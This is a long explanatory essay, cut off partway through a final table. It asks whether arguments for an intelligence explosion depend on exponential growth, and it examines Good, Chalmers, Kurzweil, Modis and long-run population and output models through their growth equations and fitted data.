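# Does the case for an intelligence explosion depend on exponential growth in general intelligence?

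## What is an intelligence explosion, and what kinds of growth could it involve?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, far past the human level, that would occur because each generation of machines designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Writers often combine it with a second idea, that the intelligence of humans and machines together grows exponentially, by a constant percentage per year, and that this growth will end in a technological singularity, a break in human history. Both ideas involve very fast change, but one can accept either without the other, because Good reasoned about what a certain kind of machine could do once it existed, while the second idea is a projection of a trend.

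### Good's argument

In the passage that most later writers quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make.

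The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the intermediate steps of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine after it, and if each does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

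No step in this argument involves a date, a rate or a historical trend, so a change in a trend can't refute it. But even if every machine is more intelligent than its maker, intelligence could still grow slowly, or by smaller and smaller steps towards a ceiling. An explosion also requires the steps to stay large and come fast. Chalmers supplies a premise for this, while Good, in his well-known passage, simply asserts that an explosion would follow.

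In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that point science would develop explosively, which a note defines as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares future progress with past progress and does not specify a growth curve. The essay does use the word "exponentially", but in a forecast about the next eight years or so of work on artificial intelligence, and the explosion does not depend on that forecast. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds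 on" that there was none.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this subject separately. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge began using the word in the 1980s, and Ray Kurzweil popularized it. It came to cover so many claims that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Chalmers finds this classification useful and adopts it.

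Advocates of one school, of whom Kurzweil is the best known, argue that technological change accelerates because each advance speeds up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Those who hold the strong form of this view believe that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that we can therefore predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

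Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" school, emphasizes unpredictability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". On this view, a person would need to be about as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Vinge remarks that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

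The remaining school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky adds that this growth need not be smoothly exponential.

The three views support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. Someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines has to assume that the world will still be predictable after they arrive, which contradicts Vinge. The forecaster also has to assume that designers who think at the speed of transistors would make progress no faster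 than human engineers did, which contradicts Good. If the trend did continue unchanged through the arrival of such machines, that would be evidence against a strong intelligence explosion.

Chalmers notes that "singularity" can loosely mean any accelerating change with unpredictable results, or very strictly mean a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses the word for Good's mechanism. It is less confusing to call that mechanism an "intelligence explosion", and to keep "technological singularity" for the break in history and "mathematical singularity" for the finite date at which a growth curve reaches infinity.

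### Smarter, faster or more numerous

A rise in machine intelligence can mean that a machine solves problems no earlier machine could, that machines solve the same problems faster, or just that there are more machines. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as logically independent, meaning that either could explode without the other.

He illustrates a speed explosion with an argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996 (and no longer endorses as a forecast). Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed passes every finite level within four years. The argument makes the designers faster but not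 more intelligent. Vinge called the result of speed alone "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would amount to much more, since even a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, might not add up to one human insight.

The growth of numbers can be just as dramatic on paper. Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), began with a machine roughly as good as a human at solving scientific problems and supposed that people build ten thousand duplicates of it, about enough to match the whole community of computer scientists. The cost of computing had been halving every four years or so. With twice as many researchers at work, it would halve in two. Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who cut the cost faster still. Solomonoff wrote this as two equations:

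dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, R the rate of spending on machines, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and A a constant. If the first ten thousand machines cost 100 million dollars and spending continues at ten million a year, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Neither equation has a term for how clever any one machine is. (Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and put the likely growth over those 11 years at a factor of at least 100.)

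Total intelligence, the supposed sum of the intelligence of all humans and machines, can grow without any machine becoming more intelligent. If a program never improved but the number of running copies doubled every year, the machine part of the sum would grow exponentially while the doubling continued, even though no copy could do anything the first could not. Faster chips would have the same effect if the sum counts work done per hour. Conversely, one prototype a thousand times as intelligent as a person would add almost nothing to a total that includes some eight billion human minds. Rapid growth in total intelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the intelligence explosion Good described.

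The line between more machines and a better machine is not sharp. Good thought that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one of them or several. Solomonoff, in an afterthought to his paper, suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would produce much more than n times the science, because its parts, unlike two human colleagues, have full access to one another. A large enough group of fast artificial researchers might also find the design for a more intelligent successor, but that is a claim about research and has to be argued for separately. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), makes a similar complaint about recent economic models in which AI systems only become cheaper to run. He writes that these models describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. He regards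 them as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### The shapes of growth

For any of these quantities, "fast growth" could mean fast absolute growth, which is the amount added per unit of time, or fast relative growth, which is the percentage added per unit of time. A rise from 1 to 2 is the same absolute increase as a rise from 2 to 3, but the same relative increase as a rise from 2 to 4.

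Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays the same. David Thorstad observes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because its percentage rate is constant by definition. Super-exponential growth also accelerates in relative terms, so its percentage rate keeps rising and its doubling times shrink.

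One formula covers several of these cases. Let A be some measure of a machine's capability and let its rate of increase depend on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^p

Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth that leads to a mathematical singularity. If p = 2, k = 1/10 and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t/10), with t in years. The comparison below shows this curve with a linear and an exponential curve that have the same starting level and slope.

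| Years | Linear: 1 + t/10 | Exponential: e^(t/10) | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | no value |

The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years before the formula divides by zero. Early on, it is close to the exponential. After two years the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

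Super-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution is a double exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three, but it remains finite at every later time.

Logistic growth, the S-shaped curve, begins almost exactly like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at first by about 10% a year, with a ceiling of 100. After 10 years it is 2.67, compared with 2.72 for a pure exponential. After 50 years it is 60, and the exponential is 148. Thorstad gives world population as a real example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted population growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected population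 to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Hardly anyone takes the infinities literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. Defenders of the models claim only that a hyperbola may fit part of the growth path better than an exponential would. If growth can continue for many orders of magnitude before reaching a ceiling, that part could be very important to the people living through it.

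Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most authors have therefore assumed faster growth. In a hyperbolic model that he cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. But these numbers depend on the constants as well as the shape of the curve. An exponential that doubled every month would rise a thousandfold in ten months, while the hyperbola above would take 500 years to double for the first time if its constant k were 1/1000 instead of 1/10.

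An intelligence explosion could be exponential, if the doubling time were short, or super-exponential, with or without a mathematical singularity. In any of these cases, growth could later flatten into an S-curve. The remaining questions are which arguments for an intelligence explosion need exponential growth as a premise, and whether machine intelligence or the supposed total grows exponentially at all.

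## Why do some writers think that human and machine intelligence together grow exponentially?

Nobody can measure the intelligence of all humans and machines together, so writers who say that it grows exponentially use a substitute measure. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, counts calculations per second. He estimates how many a human brain performs, multiplies by the number of people, and compares the result with what the world's computers can do. Economists who study growth over thousands of years use population or world output instead, reasoning that more people have more ideas. Computing power has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, though whether this makes machines more intelligent is a separate question. Human population and test scores have not grown exponentially, and a combined total for humans and machines would not follow a simple exponential either.

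### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Exponential growth is a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth, meaning the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially.

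The 49 machines belong to five technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. In his view each technology follows an S-curve, but as one levels off, people put money and effort into the next, so the overall trend stays exponential. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* gives the vacuum tube as an example. Engineers kept shrinking tubes during the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

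Kurzweil explains the trend by two feedback loops. Each stage of a technology supplies better tools for building the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the next stage. He thinks the same law applies to biological evolution and all of technology. Cells took billions of years to evolve and humans took millions, while the printing press took about a century to spread and the web took a few years. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His evidence for this wider claim is a list of milestones, which is much weaker than a record of what computers cost.

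### From knowledge to a double exponential

Kurzweil derives his growth curves in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge increases at a rate proportional to computing power:

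V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and computing power with it. This is the case p = 1 of the general formula dA/dt = kA^p. The result requires the yearly gain in knowledge to be strictly proportional to computing power. If doubling computing power less than doubled the gain, growth would be slower than exponential. If the gain were proportional to computing power raised to some power greater than 1, growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil has no measurements of W to settle this. He considers proportionality a conservative assumption because separate inventions usually multiply each other's effects (a better chip design and a better algorithm each speed up the same calculation).

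To get the double exponential, he adds the money. Let N be the resources that people devote to computing, and suppose that these also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now increases in proportion to N times V, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

Suppose that knowledge at first grows by 10% a year and that spending doubles every decade. After ten years knowledge grows at 20% a year and after twenty at 40%, so its doubling time falls from about seven years to three and a half and then to less than two. The acceleration comes entirely from the growth in spending, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. If spending levelled off, knowledge in this model would go back to ordinary exponential growth.

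Kurzweil also considered models with a mathematical singularity, such as dW/dt = W². He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential. He proposed dW/dt = W + W ln W instead. The W ln W term represents a network effect. If a network is worth about log n to each of its n users, its total value is about n log n. The solution is again a double exponential, close to the one in Ord's example, and it stays finite at every date.

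Finite matter and energy would stop a double exponential too, since it grows without bound. Kurzweil accepted that physical limits would eventually matter, but he thought this was a couple of centuries away. His choice between the two kinds of curve therefore rests mostly on how well they fit the twentieth-century data.

The curve that he fitted to those data, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

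log₁₀S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve's doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. For 2023 it gives 10^16 calculations per second. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book, finds, using data from his later book, that the machines of 2023 fell short of this by a factor of about 100. If the curve was about right for 2000, computing per dollar has since doubled roughly every year and a half, which is still fast exponential growth, but the doubling time has stopped shrinking.

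### Milestones and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis collected most of the milestones Kurzweil uses to illustrate the acceleration of history, and he is also one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complains that Kurzweil presented the lists of milestones as independent when they were not. Modis had filled in the dates on one list himself, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. A third was a biology professor's class assignment from the internet. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as if it were a further source. Modis also dismisses the R² values Kurzweil gives for his exponential fits. R² measures correlation, and a steep line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated, so a high value does not show that the fitted curve is the right one.

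In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) turned the milestones into a growth curve. He grouped 302 dated events into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the internet, and treated each cluster as a milestone. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change each milestone brings is then a constant divided by the gap after it, so the calculated change must grow if the gaps shrink. There is no separate measurement of change to check the result against.

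The gap after the last milestone was still open, so Modis had 27 points to fit. He could fit them with an exponential or with the rising half of a bell curve, which describes the yearly growth of something that follows an S-curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* likewise notes that the same data can be read either way. But the bell curve put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many more to follow in little more than a year.

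An exponential curve leads to infinity here because the horizontal axis counts milestones, not years. If each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, all the later gaps add up to a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. Growth that is exponential per milestone is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time. A straight line on a milestone chart with a logarithmic vertical scale is not evidence for constant percentage growth per year.

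In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential trend had not appeared. But his own curve has needed adjusting too. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a shorter list of 14 human milestones. The latest is artificial intelligence, which it dates to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. The last three gaps between milestones on this list are 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis believes we are now at about the peak and expects the next milestone around 2050. That gap would be 27 years, no longer than the last, so the slowdown is still a forecast.

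The acceleration that both curves describe may not be real. Modis points out that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could crowd the milestones towards the present. Someone told him, for example, that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, but he doubts that anybody will agree in a thousand years.

Modis's main objection to Kurzweil is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. In logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, so it falls as growth nears its ceiling. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when the old one is exhausted. Modis answers that the whole series of S-curves also fits inside a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

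Modis is surely right that growth has to end somewhere, but the ceiling is very hard to find from early data. The S-curve he fits to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion, while the one he fits to population since the time of Christ levels off around the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as many.

Modis also tries to limit how much growth can remain after a curve begins to look explosive. Using the world's population, US oil production and Moore's law, he concluded in 2006 that this point comes at between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling, which leaves less than hundredfold growth. He inferred that supercomputers would never exceed 10^25 operations per second, while Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond. But Modis explains in the same article that an exponential has no special point where it takes off, and that the place where it seems to bend changes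 with the vertical scale. His limit therefore depends on when an observer judges that the curve looks explosive.

The forecasts in Modis's 2012 chapter also suggest that knowing all exponential growth ends doesn't help much in predicting how many doublings a particular trend has left. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited as evidence that growth was slowing, had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, has 80 billion, although it is a different type of processor. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% of people in ten years, but more than two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024.

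### Kurzweil's sum for the 2040s

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. The machine intelligence created in that year, he writes, will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs how he arrives at this figure. The arithmetic is simple:

- A brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and there are about 10^10 people, so humanity performs 10^16 × 10^10 = 10^26.
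- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
- The world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is 10^9 times $1,000, so it will add 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second every year.
- Dividing 10^35 by the human 10^26 leaves 10^9, a billion.

The same calculation gives a smaller multiple for the early 2030s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second by then, so a trillion dollars would buy 10^26, adding the equivalent of all human brains combined each year. He did not count this as the singularity because he thought it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough.

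The book's date of 2045 is about four years earlier than the curve in its appendix implies, since that curve reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2049. In 2045 it gives only about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make that year's new machines 24 million times as powerful as humanity instead of a billion times. The estimate for the brain is also uncertain. Kurzweil uses 10^16 calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, but gives 10^19 for one that models the important details of every neuron and connection. The higher estimate reduces the multiple from a billion to a million. Kurzweil usually answers that such errors move the date by only a few years. This is correct on his curve, where $1,000 buys a thousand times more computing only six years later. With a constant doubling time of a year and a half, the delay would be fifteen years.

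AI Impacts has two objections to the sum itself. One is that Kurzweil compares the machines that people build in one year with all the brains that exist. To compare human with machine capacity, he should have counted all the machines in use, though this makes little difference in practice if hardware lasts only a few years.

The other objection is more serious. Nothing in the argument singles out a billionfold as the turning point. AI Impacts allows that the number might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but sees no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive too. If a millionfold were enough, or parity, the same trend would give a different date. The exponential tells Kurzweil when computing will reach a given level, but he has to choose the level himself. (The publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book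 promises that people will enhance their intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045, which is a claim about individuals and not about the total.)

### How much computing the world has

Kurzweil's data describe the best machines available for a given price. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, instead measured how much computing the world owned by adding up the capacity of installed devices over the two decades to 2007. In that year, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. This capacity had grown by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28% a year, stored information by 23%, and broadcasting by only 6%.

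A broader count of devices from the same research shows faster and accelerating growth. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, computing capacity rose 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Those increases equal annual growth of about 71%, 87% and 100%. If that trend continued, by the mid-2040s the world would be adding capacity of about 10^35 calculations per second each year, as Kurzweil predicted. But the essay expresses doubt that it makes sense to extend a trend from 1986–2007 that far.

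Even after this growth, the world's computers had only a tiny fraction of the computing capacity of the world's brains. In a passage that Mother Jones (2011) quoted, Hilbert and López compared the instructions per second of all general-purpose computers with the maximum number of nerve impulses in a single brain, about 10^17 per second, and put them in the same ballpark. If one instruction counts as one calculation, Kurzweil's lower figure for the brain makes the computers of 2007 equivalent to about 640 people, or around one part in 16 million of the combined human and machine total.

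If human capacity stayed near 10^26 and machine capacity kept growing by 58% a year from its 2007 level, the total would not grow exponentially at a single rate. As late as 2033, machines would still make up only about 1% of the total, which would grow at about the same slow rate as the human population. Machines would match human capacity around 2043 and make up about 96% of the total by 2050, when it would be growing at over 55% a year. The total's growth rate would rise steeply during those years, even though neither part's growth rate was rising. It would be roughly constant before and after that period, but much higher afterward.

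These dates are only as accurate as Kurzweil's conversion between brains and computers, and the calculation leaves out AI chips. But whatever the exact dates, when a small, fast-growing quantity is added to a large, slow-growing one, the sum looks almost flat for a long time and then rises quickly. So if Kurzweil's measure is right, exponential growth in computing would not have shown up as exponential growth in total intelligence over the past century.

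### The human part of the total

World population rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to more than 8 billion today, but it now grows by less than 1% a year, and that rate is falling. If the human contribution is to grow exponentially for long, people will have to become more intelligent or achieve more together.

Scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by about three IQ points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. A constant number of points per decade is linear growth, not exponential. Percentage changes in IQ also aren't meaningful, because the tests rank people against others of their age. Even if three points on an average of 100 counted as a 3% rise, that would be about 0.3% a year, which is less than population growth.

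The Flynn effect has since reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that test scores of Norwegian military conscripts rose among men born from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same pattern appeared when they compared brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot explain it. Researchers have also found declines in Denmark and Finland. They still dispute the causes of both the rise and the decline, and both may reflect changes in schooling or familiarity with tests more than changes in the ability to reason.

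Chalmers had argued that, if nothing prevents it, machines far more intelligent than humans will exist within centuries. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were already rising (the Flynn effect) and culture was developing, and that these processes would eventually produce arbitrarily large increases in intelligence without an explosion.

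Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time scale. At three points per decade, the Flynn effect adds 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than any alive today, but Chalmers was writing about systems as far above the cleverest humans as humans are above mice. He granted that economic and cultural development might be more powerful. Hanson had observed that communities made a gain as large as the one from mice to humans over the past 100,000 years, and suggested that faster growth could repeat it within centuries. Chalmers found no argument for such an enormous speed-up. The reversal of the Flynn effect strengthens his reply, since even the 90 points assume three centuries of uninterrupted gains.

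### Population and world output over thousands of years

Hanson's appeal to culture and economic growth belongs to an older line of research that treats people and their inventions as parts of one feedback loop. More people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and growth speeds up. If intelligence is whatever solves problems and produces inventions, the output of this loop is perhaps the closest thing to a long record of humanity's total intelligence.

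Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gave the best-known example in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Doomsday*, they announced that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they took 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958, and fitted them with

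dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k)

where N is the population. The best value for k was about 1, so that the percentage growth rate was proportional to the population itself. The authors' explanation was that people cooperate, and that a larger population is therefore better at overcoming natural limits than a smaller one.

The fitted curve is N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, with t as the calendar year. It doubles each time the distance to the end of 2026 halves. Set beside the population estimates of the United Nations, it did well for four decades:

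| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

World population was still above the curve in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published a note titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But its growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fallen. To follow the curve, population had to be growing by almost 4% a year in 2000 and by over 50% in 2025. The slowdown was hard to see in the totals for decades because earlier growth had put the population above the curve. A quantity can therefore stay close to a curve long after its growth rate has started to fall.

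*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would eventually have stopped the hyperbolic growth, but it does not seem to be what slowed population growth in practice. Modis argues more convincingly that as living standards rose, people found things they preferred to having more children. Birth rates fell while food production per head was still increasing.

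The economist Michael Kremer modeled the feedback loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention at no extra cost, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed that population rises until income falls back to subsistence, so technology determines how many people the land can support. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which produces the hyperbola of von Foerster and colleagues.

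Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to one million BC. Growth rates rose with population through most of history, but fell below that trend in recent decades. His model explains the fall by assuming that families have fewer children once income is high enough. He also found support in a natural experiment. Rising seas separated the inhabited continents and some islands around 10,000 BC, and by about 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. These five places also differ in geography and crops, and five is a small sample, so the comparison supports the model but doesn't prove it.

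In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) took estimates of world output over two million years and found that a combination of three exponentials fitted them well. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. On this account, growth is exponential within each era and accelerates during the transitions between eras. Hanson tentatively suggested that another transition of similar size could bring a doubling time of about two weeks.

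Three eras and two transitions are very little evidence for a fourth era. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also hard to accept, because the fitted curve was still rising towards that rate and the world economy has never doubled that quickly. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than 20 years.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks. He fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the expected growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and chance can push the economy above or below its expected path for long periods. His median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the system is unstable and that the model leaves something out. The model fits the broad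 history fairly well, but it fits the most recent part, for which the data are best, less well. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicts, and slower in the past few decades.

That slowdown is also visible in productivity. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, when computing was growing explosively.

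The early figures in all these series are rough. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and estimates of output for that time are partly derived from estimates of population. With only a few uncertain points, a smooth hyperbola and a series of successively faster exponentials can both seem to fit well. The data do rule out a single exponential over the whole period. At today's population growth rate of just under 1% a year, two people would have become 8 billion in about 2,500 years.

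Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that growth slowed recently because the feedback loop broke. The industrial revolution made the world richer, but richer societies stopped turning their extra output into extra people, so the supply of new researchers grew more slowly. He suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers. If machines can do the research, growth might accelerate again even though the hyperbolic trend ended in the 1960s.

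## Which arguments for an intelligence explosion need an exponential trend?

Of the main arguments for very fast growth in machine intelligence, only Kurzweil's needs an existing exponential trend. The others start from a machine that is good at AI research and rest on what it would build next. They still need assumptions about how large and how fast future improvements will be, but a long record of exponential growth would not be enough to establish these.

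Kurzweil's argument needs an exponential trend to continue: the number of calculations per second that the world can buy must keep doubling quickly until the 2040s. The twentieth-century record is direct evidence for this because it covers the same quantity. If the doublings stopped in 2030, he would have no reason to expect machines a billion times as powerful as humanity in 2045.

Other early writers also gave dates. Chalmers lists Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, whose 1996 essay put the singularity in 2021. Both dates have passed. This counts against Yudkowsky's early argument, which had the doubling of computer speed as a premise, but not against Good's argument, which did not depend on his date.

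### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
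3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

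Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Neither argument involves a trend in hardware. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck, which made hardware curves a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

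He does appeal to the history of computing for the second premise, citing how soon new computer products become obsolete. He expects people to create AI by a method that they can then extend. Human reproduction is not such a method, because people cannot make babies more intelligent by improving how they conceive them, but programmers can improve almost any program. The premise needs only some further progress after machines reach the human level, so linear progress would be enough.

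The third premise rests on Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system exceeding its creator by at least δ. To show that each system can create the next, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

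The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink exponentially, in which case the sequence would approach a limit. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers points out that his definitions exclude this, because δ is the same positive number for every generation. McDermott could still deny that such a sequence of machines will exist, but he would need a reason to reject the proportionality thesis, and the fact that some series converge is not one.

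A fixed gain per generation is linear growth, so the formal step from AI+ to AI++ does not need exponential growth, even in the future. The three sequences in the table below all start at an arbitrary level of 100 and have a first gain of 10.

| Generation | Each gain half the last | Fixed gain of 10 | Gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
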